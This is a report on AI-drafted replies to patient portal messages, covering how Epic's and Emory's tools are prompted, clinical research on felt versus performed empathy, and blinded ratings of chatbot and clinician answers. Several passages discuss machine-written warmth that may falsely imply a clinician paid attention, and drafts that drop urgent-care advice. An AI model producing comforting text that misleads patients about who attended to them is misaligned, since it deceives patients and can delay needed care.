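# Risks of Machine-Written Empathy in Messages from Clinicians to Patients

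## How AI-drafted replies to patients work

A patient portal is a secure website or app where patients read their medical records and exchange messages with their care team. Since 2023, many American health systems have connected a large language model, a type of AI that generates text from a written prompt, to the inbox that receives these messages. The model drafts a reply, and a doctor, nurse or other clinician sends it, edits it or discards it. In blinded tests, beginning with a comparison of chatbot and physician answers to questions from a public forum, readers have usually judged machine-written replies more empathetic than those written by clinicians. Whether patients benefit from machine-written replies is harder to determine.

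### From the patient's message to the clinician's reply

Most experience with AI-drafted replies in live use comes from customers of Epic, the largest US vendor of electronic health records. Epic's patient portal is called MyChart, and its drafting tool is called Art, short for Augmented Response Technology.

When a patient writes to ask whether a new tablet could explain her rash, software first sorts the message by type. *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* describes four types that Epic had predefined and UW Health in Wisconsin used: general questions, test results, medications, and paperwork such as employers' forms. Later, Snider (2026), in *Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring*, counts 16 categories at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. One message can fall into several of these, so a question about changing a dose after a blood test goes under both medication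 and results. Emory's software also forwards administrative messages directly to administrative staff, so nurses handle fewer of them.

The type of message determines what the model receives. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* describes a system in which the prompt included recent results when a patient wrote about laboratory results, and the list of active medications when a patient requested a refill. UW Health's prompts contained the patient's question, some structured data (name, age, allergies, medications) and the most recent clinical note. This is a small part of the record, so something the patient confided three visits ago reaches the model only if a clinician repeated it in the latest note.

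The prompt also contains instructions, and some of Emory's are about warmth. The hospital's team added the word "empathetic" to the description of tone and instructed the model to write as a clinician who knows the patient well. The model's only information about the patient is an allergy list, an appointment list and whatever else the prompt pulls in. For questions about symptoms or a diagnosis, the prompt asks for a very brief answer followed by three asterisks, which mark a gap for the clinician to fill. Emory's stated aim was to keep the model from diagnosing or prescribing.

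These instructions need updating when the model changes, because a new model writes differently. When Emory moved to GPT-5.1 in April 2026, the drafts became wordier, ended more often with invitations to keep talking, and tended to include advice on what to do if symptoms got worse. Snider reports a fix for each problem. For the last, the model is instructed to leave out precautionary advice about urgent or emergency care unless another instruction explicitly calls for it. This is defensible as long as staff catch worrying messages by other means, and Emory's policy is for staff to telephone any patient whose symptoms need investigation. But if staff miss such a message, the draft will lack advice that might have sent the patient to hospital.

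*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reproduces a real 103-word AI draft to a patient with a sore elbow and a recovered knee. The draft first expresses gladness about the knee, then mentions a possible x-ray or physical therapy for the elbow and leaves both for the coming appointment. It explains where test results will appear, invites the patient to book another visit for any further concerns, and ends with a disclosure that software generated part of the message. The physician's own reply was 59 words long and also began with "I'm glad to".

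The clinician sees the patient's message and the draft inside the record and can start from the draft or a blank page. Emory limits the tool to physicians, advanced practice providers and nurses who have watched a training video, passed a quiz and signed a statement that they understand the limits of AI. Training elsewhere seems less thorough. In *AI Insights from the Arch Collaborative 2026*, Anderson, Beyer and Blauer (2026) surveyed clinicians at 12 organizations that use Epic. Fewer than a quarter of those who had adopted AI tools of any kind agreed that they had received adequate training in using AI-generated content. Many drafts also go unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that the software at one New York health system produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply.

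Draft quality depends heavily on the set-up around the model. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages from radiation oncology patients without knowing which system had produced them. On a five-point scale of overall quality, Epic's drafts averaged 2.95. Two hospital-managed systems, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39. Findings about AI drafts therefore apply to the configuration tested at the time, and results from 2023 may not describe what patients receive now.

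### Why health systems adopted the tools

The main reason for using AI to draft replies is the volume of patient messages. *Trends in Patient Portal Messages, Office Visits, and Telephone Encounters* (Long, McAdams-DeMarco and colleagues, 2026) analysed Epic records from 2,067 hospitals and 47,100 clinics. Annual portal messages per patient rose 153%, from 0.99 in 2020 to 2.5 in 2025. Over the same years, office visits rose 17% and messages from clinicians and other staff rose 24%, according to Healthcare Dive's account of the study. At Emory, patients' requests for medical advice rose from about 173,000 in December 2023 to 268,000 in December 2025.

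Much of this work brings in no money. Medicare's billing codes for portal messages cover only exchanges that involve medical decision-making and take more than five minutes of a clinician's time within seven days. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that few physicians bill for messages. Charging does not seem to reduce the number of messages much. Cleveland Clinic's chief information officer says that billing has not reduced volume there, according to *Health systems charged for MyChart messages. The inbox kept growing anyway* (Bruce, 2026). According to AONL's *Patient portal messages climb, altering care delivery*, an editorial that accompanied the study by Long and colleagues urged health systems to put inbox time into clinicians' schedules, because otherwise clinicians will answer after hours and burn out, or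 some patients may go without an answer.

A tool that promised to write the first draft was easy to sell in those conditions. Epic announced its pilot in April 2023, according to the American Society of Nephrology's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*. By August 2024, Epic said 150 health systems and medical groups were using the tool and that it was producing a million drafts a month, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic touts new AI applications to streamline charting*.

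In January and February 2026, 19% of physicians said they used AI to draft replies to portal messages, up from 9% in 2024, according to the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). The share in late 2026 is probably higher, since half of the physicians who thought the tool relevant to their practice were already using it or expected to within the year. The survey also leaves out nurses, who answer many of these messages and, as Anderson and colleagues found, use AI in message work more than physicians do. The largest figures for 2026 cover more than drafts. Epic says that 85% of its customers are live with generative AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*, but that total includes note-writing, billing and patient-facing tools.

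The tools have also spread to related tasks. Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, uses Art to draft the comments that clinicians attach to test results, and reports more than 55,000 messages written with its help.

Customers disagree about how useful the drafts are. KLAS's *Epic AI*, based on interviews with leaders at 30 organizations, found that the leaders often named message drafts among both the most and the least useful of Epic's AI tools. The complaint was that clinicians spent too long editing replies to complex questions. Claims of large savings also need scrutiny. Snider credits drafts and automatic routing with cutting the average life of a message at Emory from 6.55 days to 2.54. Most of that fall had happened by December 2024, before automatic routing began and only months after the first three departments got drafts. That year, Emory also centralized its handling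 of primary care messages and enforced new rules for prescription renewals.

### Reviewed drafts and unsupervised chatbots

A draft reply differs from a chatbot that answers patients on its own, because nobody reads the chatbot's reply before the patient does. Epic sells both. HIT Consultant's *Epic Unveils 'Agent Factory' and Custom Foundation Models at HIMSS 2026* (2026) reports that Sutter Health was the first to go live with Ask Emmie, a conversational AI inside MyChart. *Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who had exchanged friendly messages about refills and an appointment with a clinic representative named Jennifer. She asked to say hello when she arrived, and learned that Jennifer was a chatbot.

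When a licensed clinician reviews an AI draft before sending it, they can catch errors and are responsible for the message. But the message also arrives under the name of someone the patient knows, which creates a different risk. Unlike Jennifer's patient, who was mistaken about whether a person was there at all, a patient who receives a lightly checked draft knows a person is involved but may misjudge how much of the concern it expresses is that person's.

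### Felt, expressed and perceived empathy

Felt empathy is a clinician's own understanding of, and emotional response to, a patient's situation. Expressed empathy is words or behaviour that convey understanding and concern, whether or not anyone feels them. Perceived empathy is how empathetic a reader judges a message or clinician to be.

In ordinary conversation the three usually occur together, though not always. Drafting tools separate them. Emory's prompt tells the tool to express empathy, so the draft does so before any clinician has read the patient's message. The nurse who then sends the draft may feel nothing in particular, or may care a good deal and be glad of sentences there was no time to write, and the patient cannot tell which is true.

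Campos and colleagues cite critics who use "artificial empathy" to mean warm text with no recognition of suffering behind it. They also draw on a meta-analysis of what patients and caregivers value in humane care, including empathy and a clinician's continued interest in how the patient gets on. Empathy here means a genuine, emotionally engaged awareness of the patient's experience. Neither is a property of a single message. Most studies of AI replies measure perceived empathy, and many rely on proxy raters, who score a reply without being the patient who asked the question.

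### Reading the ratings: the standardized mean difference

Studies score empathy on different scales, so reviewers convert each result to a standardized mean difference (SMD) before pooling them. The SMD is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary around their average.

Suppose one team rates replies on a five-point scale. AI replies average 4.0 and clinicians' replies 3.5, with a standard deviation of 1.0, so the SMD is (4.0 − 3.5) / 1.0 = 0.5. A second team uses a scale from 0 to 100 and finds averages of 70 and 60, with a standard deviation of 20. The SMD is 10 / 20, again 0.5, so the two results count as equally large. If scores follow a bell curve, an SMD of 0.5 means that the average AI reply scores higher than about 69% of clinicians' replies.

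An SMD divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation, so the same gap gives a larger SMD when scores vary less. If the scores in the first study had clustered more tightly, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same half-point gap would have given an SMD of 1.0, and the AI's lead would have looked twice as big even though the averages hadn't changed. An SMD also doesn't show whether half a point matters to patients.

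### From the wording of a message to a patient's health

The wording of a message affects the rating it gets, but a higher rating for a warmer draft shows better care only if two other things are true. The rating has to reflect something about what the patient then believes and does, such as trusting the advice, taking the tablets or coming in, and those beliefs and actions have to improve the patient's health.

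AI-drafted replies can fail patients without any sign in the empathy ratings. For example, a patient might feel dizzy two weeks after starting a blood pressure drug. One reply acknowledges how unsettling that must be and explains that dizziness is common early on and usually passes. Another flatly tells the patient to stand up slowly and come in on Thursday for a pressure check. Most raters would probably call the first reply more empathetic. It spares the patient worry and a trip if the dizziness is harmless, but the second reply is better care if the dose is too high. The empathy score is the same in both cases. Empathy can also improve care, as its advocates hope, when a patient who feels heard mentions the symptom that matters.

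Memorial Hermann reports that patients sent 32% fewer follow-up messages about test results when clinicians had started from Art's draft. This is a direct measure of behaviour, but the count alone doesn't show why patients sent fewer messages. They may have understood their results better. The comments may instead have soothed some who should have asked more, or clinicians may have chosen the draft mainly for simple results.

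Researchers study each link differently. For the wording, they analyse the content of drafts or test whether models trained to sound warm become less accurate. For the rating, they run blinded comparisons and experiments that vary whether readers learn that an AI was involved. Most of the research has been on ratings. Guo and colleagues reviewed 366 US studies of portal messaging published up to September 2025. Of these, 35 dealt with AI-drafted replies, and most of the 35 used simulated or de-identified messages, so no patient was waiting for an answer. The review excluded research letters and studies from other countries, so the true number of studies on AI-drafted replies is higher.

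Live studies use the record system's logs to track what clinicians do after a draft appears. The stronger studies have comparison groups. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarizes a trial by Tai-Seale and colleagues in which 25 physicians got drafts immediately, 27 got them later and 70 served as controls. The logs record clinicians' reading time, edits and message length, but to learn what patients believe or intend, researchers mostly have to ask them, often about invented cases.

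Guo and colleagues found 102 studies of outcomes and effectiveness, many with favourable results, including links between messaging and better diabetes care and blood pressure control. These studies examined the use of messaging, regardless of the messages' tone. The evidence on how empathy affects health is older and comes largely from in-person care.

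## What clinical research says about felt and performed empathy

Doctors disagreed about whether they should feel anything for their patients long before software could draft a sympathetic reply. The research that grew out of this dispute is the best evidence on how much patients benefit from a clinician's feelings as opposed to the clinician's actions.

### Detached concern and its critics

For much of the twentieth century, American doctors aimed for detached concern, suppressing their own emotions and relying on a sense of duty to stay attentive. William Osler, whose views shaped the profession early in the century, held that a doctor needs a steady heart rate at terrible sights to see into a patient's inner life. Renée Fox and Harold Lief later observed that the detachment medical students used to dissect a cadaver also seemed to help them listen to patients without becoming involved.

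There were practical reasons for the ideal. According to *Emotion Transfer, Emotion Regulation, and Empathy-Related Processes in Physician-Patient Interactions*, emotional involvement can distort a doctor's judgement and lead to over-treatment. Doctors also dampen their response to images of painful procedures, and some researchers think doctors couldn't perform such procedures otherwise.

Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and bioethicist, argued in her 2001 book *From Detached Concern to Empathy* that detachment keeps doctors from getting information they need. *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) illustrates the point with a patient who is both exhausted and depressed. She may have felt physically exhausted first and become depressed when she couldn't work, or depressing thoughts may have exhausted her every morning. The two histories suggest different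 diagnoses, and patients often don't volunteer which is theirs. In the observational studies the paper cites, patients began with a hint, such as saying anxiously that a headache kept coming back, and told the rest only if the doctor seemed to notice the worry.

The same paper reports that patients trusted doctors who seemed genuinely worried about them, and that trust predicted whether they followed medical advice. It also reports that cancer patients who felt their doctor empathized when giving the diagnosis looked for treatment and support more actively afterwards. But these studies were observational, so empathy may not have caused these outcomes. A patient who is ready to confide is also easier to respond to. The studies also recorded what patients sensed, which may differ from what the doctor felt.

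Halpern argues that clinicians need curiosity as well as feeling. In one of Halpern's cases, a woman in her fifties was left by her husband just after her second leg amputation. She refused dialysis. Her doctors came to share her hopelessness, and within a day they had turned up her morphine and she had died. A week earlier, the same doctors had expected her to have a reasonable quality of life. She had also recovered from similar despair after her first amputation, but the doctors never asked whether this despair would last. Halpern says they lacked "engaged curiosity," an emotional interest that leads the clinician to keep asking questions.

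In another case, Halpern approached a suddenly paralysed businessman with gentle sorrow, and he lost interest in talking. He responded better to a firm, businesslike manner, and began to trust Halpern after he shouted and Halpern listened calmly. A drafting tool can't adjust its tone this way within a single message, because it writes before anyone knows how the patient will react. If the patient has typed a hint, the model can acknowledge it, but following it up takes another message and someone who wants to know the answer.

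The evidence only partly supports the worry that feeling wears doctors out. Gleichgerrcht and Decety (2013), in *Empathy in Clinical Practice*, surveyed 7,584 physicians. Satisfaction from caring for others was strongly associated with concern for patients and with taking their perspective. Burnout and secondary trauma were more closely related to physicians' own distress and difficulty identifying their feelings. Defenders of detachment had treated concern and distress as the same thing. Kerasidou and Horn (2016), in *Making space for empathy*, argue that the ideal of detachment is harmful because it discourages doctors from engaging with their own feelings.

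Many clinicians compromise by correctly acknowledging a patient's emotional state without sharing it. *Clinician views on optimism and empathy in primary care consultations*, an interview study, quotes a definition of empathy from the Society for General Internal Medicine that describes this approach, and concludes that clinicians should not feel guilty about "enacting" empathy to protect themselves. By that standard, much ordinary clinical empathy is already expressed without being felt.

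### Surface acting and deep acting

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild described this kind of performance in *The Managed Heart* (1983). She used the term "emotional labour" to mean managing one's own emotions to produce a feeling in someone else, as flight attendants do with nervous passengers. *Collegial surface acting emotional labour, burnout and intention to leave* distinguishes surface acting, in which workers display a feeling they know they lack, from deep acting, in which they work on themselves until they have it. A nurse facing a rude patient might put on a kind voice, or think about how frightened he must be until they feel kindly towards him.

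In *Clinical empathy as emotional labor in the patient-physician relationship* (2005), Larson and Yao applied the idea to medicine. They proposed that doctors treat empathy as part of the work and practise it as method actors do, by drawing on imagination and memory before and during a visit. They preferred deep acting, but accepted surface acting when a doctor can't immediately understand the patient. The University of Washington's *Acting techniques may help doctors empathize with their patients* (2005) gives the example of a patient whose values are entirely different from the doctor's. Larson and Yao believed that deep acting made doctors more effective healers and more satisfied with their work, but they did not test this in the article.

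Research on other jobs also links faking an emotion (surface acting) more strongly to poor well-being than trying to feel it (deep acting). *On the costs and benefits of emotional labor* (2011) pooled 95 studies of work in general. Surface acting, together with the related strain of having to show emotions one doesn't feel, correlated with poor well-being at between 0.39 and 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Deep acting was only weakly related to poor well-being, and it correlated with customer satisfaction at 0.37. Humphrey's *Emotional labor and employee outcomes* pooled 175 studies and also concluded that harm or benefit depends on the type of acting. These are correlations, so they may partly reflect exhausted people faking more.

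Studies of nurses have found similar results. *Emotional labor and burnout among nurses in Iran* describes a South Korean study in which surface acting, but not deep acting, was linked to burnout. In interviews for *Emotional Labour Behaviour of Nursing Students*, students said deep acting tired them less and helped them tailor care to the patient.

Much less is known about the effect on patients. *The influence of personal and environmental factors on professionalism in medical education* notes that surface acting may make doctors seem more empathetic to patients. But *Emotional labor as emotion regulation investigated with ecological momentary assessment*, a review of studies in which workers answered questions repeatedly during the day, cites one in which moments of surface acting were associated with less rewarding interactions and lower perceived authenticity. Findings about customers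 are weak evidence about patients waiting for a biopsy result, and none of this research shows that patients of surface-acting doctors have worse health outcomes.

A clinician who approves a drafted reply such as "I'm sorry this has been such a worrying week" is doing neither surface acting nor deep acting, because they haven't hidden irritation from anyone or worked up any sympathy. According to the Iranian paper, faking exhausts people because suppressing an emotion takes energy and insincerity lowers their sense of their own worth. A draft probably spares clinicians most of the suppression, but perhaps not the insincerity. It also gives them less reason to imagine the patient's week, and so less practice at deep acting.

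### How researchers measure empathy

Clinical research on empathy relies mainly on two questionnaires. Clinicians complete the Jefferson Scale of Empathy, rating their agreement with 20 statements on a seven-point scale. The statements focus on understanding the patient's perspective. Patients complete the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure, rating ten aspects of how the doctor dealt with them, usually from poor to excellent, for a total score between 10 and 50.

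Neither doctors' self-ratings nor patients' ratings on the CARE measure capture felt empathy directly. Licciardone, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Physician Empathy and Chronic Pain Outcomes*, note that self-ratings often capture a doctor's attitudes towards empathy instead of empathy itself. *Do Physicians CARE?* adds that doctors may give the answers they think they should. CARE measures the empathy patients perceive, and its scores tend to be high. About a quarter of patients gave the maximum score when the measure was being developed.

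If both questionnaires measured the same quality, doctors who rated themselves highly would also get high ratings from their patients. Bernardo, Cecílio-Fernandes and colleagues tested this with 51 doctors and 945 patients in Sorocaba, Brazil (*Physicians' self-assessed empathy levels do not correlate with patients' assessments*, 2018). They compared each doctor's own Jefferson score with the average of the patients' ratings, and the correlation with CARE was 0.01. With only 51 doctors, that result is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.28, but not with a strong one.

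Other studies mostly agree. *Investigating the relation between self-assessment and patients’ assessments of physicians-in-training empathy* found no correlation between 86 trainees' total scores for their own empathy and the total scores they received from 566 patients. *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* reported a correlation of 0.12. Patients who perceived more empathy were less anxious after the consultation and more satisfied with it, but clinicians' ratings of their own empathy predicted neither outcome. However, *Interventions to cultivate physician empathy* cites research in which physicians' self-ratings on the Jefferson scale did correlate with a patient questionnaire from the same developers, most strongly when the raters were real patients.

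Patients' ratings are also imperfect measures of empathy. When Bernardo and colleagues gave the same patients CARE and the Jefferson patient questionnaire, the scores correlated at only 0.56. CARE scores averaged 43.5 in the private clinic and 38.2 in the public one, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. Doctors in the public clinic may have behaved differently, but the wait and the building may also have affected patients' ratings.

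Research on AI replies rarely uses either questionnaire. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston et al., 2025) reviewed 15 comparisons of chatbots with clinicians. One used CARE, and most of the others asked a single question about how empathetic a reply was. All of them relied on proxy raters. Using the clinical scales wouldn't entirely solve this, because they were designed for interactions between people, as *From Generation to Collaboration* (Luo, Harandizadeh et al., 2026) points out. The correlation between patients' CARE ratings and their health therefore can't be assumed to hold for a proxy rater's score of a written reply.

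### Does empathy improve patients' health?

The best-known study of empathy and physical health is *Physicians' Empathy and Clinical Outcomes for Diabetic Patients*, by Hojat and colleagues (2011). They gave the Jefferson Scale of Empathy to 29 family physicians and checked the records of 891 of their patients with diabetes. The high-scoring physicians had good control of blood sugar in 56% of their patients, compared with 40% for the low scorers. The figures for good control of LDL cholesterol were 59% and 44%.

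The study's use of a blood test is a strength, because a doctor's charm can't affect the result. But the study compares small groups of physicians, and those who rate themselves as empathetic may also be more conscientious about follow-up. Jefferson scores are also weakly linked to patients' perceptions of empathy, which makes the result harder to interpret. If patients can't tell which doctors score highly, feeling understood probably doesn't explain their improved blood sugar.

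Licciardone and colleagues followed 1,470 American adults with chronic low back pain for a year and divided them by the CARE score each gave their doctor at the start. The 1,133 patients who rated their doctor at 30 or higher did better on every outcome. After adjustment for other differences, their pain averaged 6.3 out of 10, compared with 6.7 for the rest, and their disability averaged 14.9 out of 24, compared with 16.8. The standardized differences ranged from 0.21 for pain to 0.30 for disability, fatigue and interference from pain.

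Patients supplied both the empathy ratings and the outcomes, so someone who was having a bad year might have rated both their doctor and their back worse. The gap between the groups generally didn't widen over the 12 months, as one might expect it to if empathetic doctors were gradually making patients better. The paper reports that empathy was more strongly associated with good outcomes than opioids or spinal surgery were. This comparison is weak evidence about the effects of treatment, because people in worse pain are more likely to get opioids and surgery.

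Randomized trials avoid most of these problems, and they show smaller effects. *The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes* (Kelley et al., 2014) pooled 13 trials that deliberately altered the relationship and measured either an objective outcome, such as blood pressure, or a validated score, such as one for pain. The standardized mean difference was 0.11. If scores were normally distributed, the average patient in the treated group would have done better than about 54% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

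*Effects of empathic and positive communication in healthcare consultations* (Howick et al., 2018) found that empathic consultations improved outcomes (pain, anxiety and satisfaction) by a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.18 across seven trials (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.32). The effect on psychological outcomes, mostly pain, was larger in trials where clinicians encouraged patients to expect improvement (SMD 0.43). However, optimism is different from empathy, and an optimistic message can mislead.

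It is unclear how long such benefits last. Licciardone and colleagues cite a review of trials that manipulated practitioners' empathy. The trials provided low-quality evidence, and none followed an empathy outcome for more than three weeks.

In the trials, researchers changed clinicians' behaviour by training them in communication or telling them how to conduct the visit, and then compared patients' outcomes. They could not assign clinicians to feel empathy. Training may have changed some clinicians' feelings as well as their manner, but the trials weren't designed to separate the two. The trials therefore provide some support for performed empathy, but they don't test whether felt empathy adds anything.

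*Components of placebo effect*, by Kaptchuk and colleagues (2008), describes an elaborate performance of this kind. They randomly assigned 262 patients with irritable bowel syndrome to a waiting list, sham acupuncture from a businesslike practitioner, or sham acupuncture from a warm one. The warm practitioners followed instructions to listen actively, express empathy and confidence, and spend time in thoughtful silence. After three weeks, 28% of the waiting-list patients reported adequate relief, compared with 44% in the businesslike group and 62% in the warm group.

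Either the scripted warmth or something delivered with it evidently helped. The warm practitioners' first visit lasted about 45 minutes, and the businesslike one lasted under five. The patients also had a person in the room who listened to their answers. A draft reply reproduces the wording of such a visit without the time or the silence. Clinicians' behaviour could carry over to machine-written text, though their feelings could not, but the words alone may have even less effect than the small effects found in the trials.

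### Three positions on machine empathy

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather argue that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". They divide empathy into a cognitive part (recognizing what someone feels), an emotional part (resonating with it) and a motivational part (wanting to help), and accept that AI may become good at recognition. They consider empathic AI impossible because empathy means imagining how this person feels in this situation, guided by one's own emotional response, which an AI system doesn't have. In their view, AI can only apply general patterns to the details of a case, so any help it gives a patient is unintentional.

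"Accident" seems the wrong word for a system that developers have trained to respond well and that usually does. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* objects that requiring feeling is stricter than medicine's usual definition of empathy, which asks a clinician to understand a patient's feelings and communicate that understanding. Montemayor and colleagues also weaken the argument from impossibility by conceding that the person giving empathy needs no special inner experience, and that the clinical benefits require the patient to *feel* empathized with. Whether a machine can produce that feeling is then an empirical question.

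Montemayor and colleagues' moral argument still holds despite this objection. A patient who feels cared for because they wrongly believe that someone is attending to them has been deceived, even if they benefit. Montemayor and colleagues also fear that health systems short of money will call software empathetic and lower everyone's expectations of human care. They were writing about machines that deal with patients directly. When a clinician reviews a draft, someone capable of empathy is involved, and the moral problem arises if the clinician barely read the patient's message.

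*The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* bases a related objection on Hegel's concept of recognition. Patients justifiably expect an encounter in which each party recognizes the other, and a chatbot can't take part in one, however kind its wording.

The psychologist Anat Perry focuses more on the effort empathy takes. In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), Perry argues that people value empathy because somebody has spent limited time and effort on them. The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026) covers a campus talk that made the same point: "Empathy is hard work." In *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026), Perry adds that this effort helps people predict how someone will treat them later. Economists and biologists call such evidence a costly signal.

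A made-up example shows how drafting tools could make a warm message weaker evidence that a doctor is attentive. Suppose half of a clinic's doctors are attentive. Attentive doctors write a warm, detailed message 80% of the time, and hurried ones 20%. A patient who gets a warm message can then be 80% confident that the doctor is attentive. Now the clinic introduces a drafting tool, and both kinds of doctor send warm messages 90% of the time. A patient who gets one can be only 50% confident, the same as before reading it. The message may be just as pleasant to read, but it no longer helps the patient judge whether the doctor is attentive.

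The experiments behind Perry's argument suggest that effort matters more for some kinds of empathy than for others. Harvard D3, a research institute, reports that when a reply only showed understanding, participants rated it almost the same whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. Perry's account probably overstates how much patients could infer about a doctor's effort before AI. Doctors have always had stock phrases, and a curt reply from an exhausted doctor late at night may have taken more effort than a gracious one at noon.

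In *In praise of empathic AI*, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) ask whether AI's expressions of empathy help people, leaving aside whether AI can empathize. People tire of empathizing and favour their own group, whereas ChatGPT stayed consistent and treated groups alike in their own informal tests. They also cite evidence that people feel as good after confiding in a chatbot as after confiding in a person. They acknowledge that ratings favouring AI's empathy came from third parties and that recipients may judge differently. They also worry that unlimited sympathy from AI could make human empathy seem meagre or validate harmful behaviour.

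Inzlicht and colleagues make their praise conditional on users knowing that the empathy comes from a machine, and they call any other arrangement dishonest and manipulative. Many health systems may not meet that condition. Unlike people who confide in a chatbot, a patient reading a message under a nurse's name may not know that a machine drafted it, so evidence about openly artificial companions doesn't justify undisclosed drafts.

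The consistency that Inzlicht and colleagues admire also has a drawback. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI replies to people seeking emotional support online. Readers preferred the AI replies, but between 83% and 90% of those replies fit a single template, mostly paraphrasing and validation followed by advice or information. GPT-4 Turbo asked the person a question in only 5.9% of its replies and never offered further help. People may well like being paraphrased, but someone with the engaged curiosity Halpern describes would have asked more questions.

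### Comfort, attention and commitment

These positions conflict less than they appear to, because a kind message can do three separate things. It can comfort the patient through its words, indicate that someone has paid attention to their situation, and commit someone to act. Inzlicht and colleagues mainly defend the comfort, while Perry and Halpern are mainly concerned with the attention.

Comfort depends least on who wrote the message. If a patient worried about a scan result reads, correctly, that most such findings are harmless, the relief is real whoever wrote the sentence, though knowing the source may reduce the relief.

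The sentence "I can see how hard these months have been" is false if nobody looked at those months, however well it reads. It therefore matters whether a clinician considers the patient's question before software adds sympathy. Luo and colleagues tested a system in which a physician considers and answers the question, and a model then edits the answer to sound warmer. They used 163 exchanges with prostate cancer patients, and their classifier labeled 91% of the questions as needing information from the patient's own record. The drafting tools that most health systems use write the sympathy first, and the clinician may or may not then consider the question.

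Commitment requires someone who is accountable for what the message promises. For this reason, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, separate perceived empathy from accountability and want an identifiable professional wherever advice needs clinical judgement. *Why care resists coding* finds that AI assistance may be compatible with ordinary care as long as clinicians remain accountable for interpretation and communication. A nurse who approves a draft saying "we'll keep a close eye on this" has made a promise on the clinic's behalf, and if she only skimmed it, the staff may not know there is anything to monitor.

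How much this matters depends on the message. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) distinguishes uses in which a patient needs only assistance from those, such as psychotherapy and long-term treatment of chronic illness, in which feeling cared for is thought to help the treatment work. Halpern similarly accepts that a patient with strep throat may want only a remedy, but warns that depression, drinking or violence at home lies behind many primary care visits that begin with a mundane physical complaint. A request for more sleeping tablets could have such a cause, which a warm, prompt reply that only arranges the refill would miss.

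## Blinded ratings of AI and clinician replies

The idea that AI answers patients more empathetically than doctors comes largely from *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, by Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023). They took 195 questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where physicians answer medical questions for free. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, answered the same questions. Licensed clinicians rated both answers to each question for quality and for "empathy or bedside manner" without knowing which was which.

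Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) report in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* that the clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic (at least 4 out of 5), compared with 4.6% of the physicians' answers. The clinicians also rated 78.5% of ChatGPT's answers as good or very good in quality, compared with 22.1% of the physicians' answers, and preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of evaluations.

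The physicians' answers averaged 52 words, and ChatGPT's averaged 211. The physicians were anonymous volunteers writing to strangers, so the 4.6% figure is a poor guide to what a patient's own doctor would write. The raters were clinicians, so their ratings don't show what the people who posted the questions would have thought of the answers.

### Two meta-analyses

Howcroft and colleagues found 15 comparisons of this kind from 2023 and 2024. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher than the clinicians. Clinicians did better in the other two, both in dermatology. Thirteen studies supplied enough data to pool, and the standardized mean difference was 0.87 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). This means a randomly chosen chatbot reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human reply about 73% of the time.

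That average covers very different results. I², an estimate of how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance, was 97%. The study by Ayers and colleagues had an SMD of 1.91. The highest SMD, 2.08, came from *Performance of Large Language Models in Patient Complaint Resolution* (Yong and Chua, 2024), which compared ChatGPT with the staff who answer a hospital's complaints. The lowest, −0.99, came from one of the dermatology studies.

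Clinicians replied to their own patients with access to the patients' records in only two of the 15 studies. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* tested AI drafts for a real portal and had an SMD of 0.48. The dermatology study had an SMD of −0.99. These two studies are the most relevant to draft replies, but their effects have opposite signs. Even the positive result is hard to interpret, because reviewers first decided whether a reply was usable and could then select empathy as a reason, rather than scoring empathy on a scale.

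Richter and colleagues found a larger SMD of 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). Their review included 10 studies, of which eight measured empathy, but they pooled only four for this figure. The review's results section lists the four as Armbruster and colleagues on general questions, Maida and colleagues on multiple sclerosis, He and colleagues on autism, and Yan and colleagues on inflammatory bowel disease. One passage in the methods lists Ayers and colleagues instead of Yan and colleagues. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, a commentary by Mishuris, Murray and Pandita (2026), incorrectly describes the pooled figure as a result across 10 studies.

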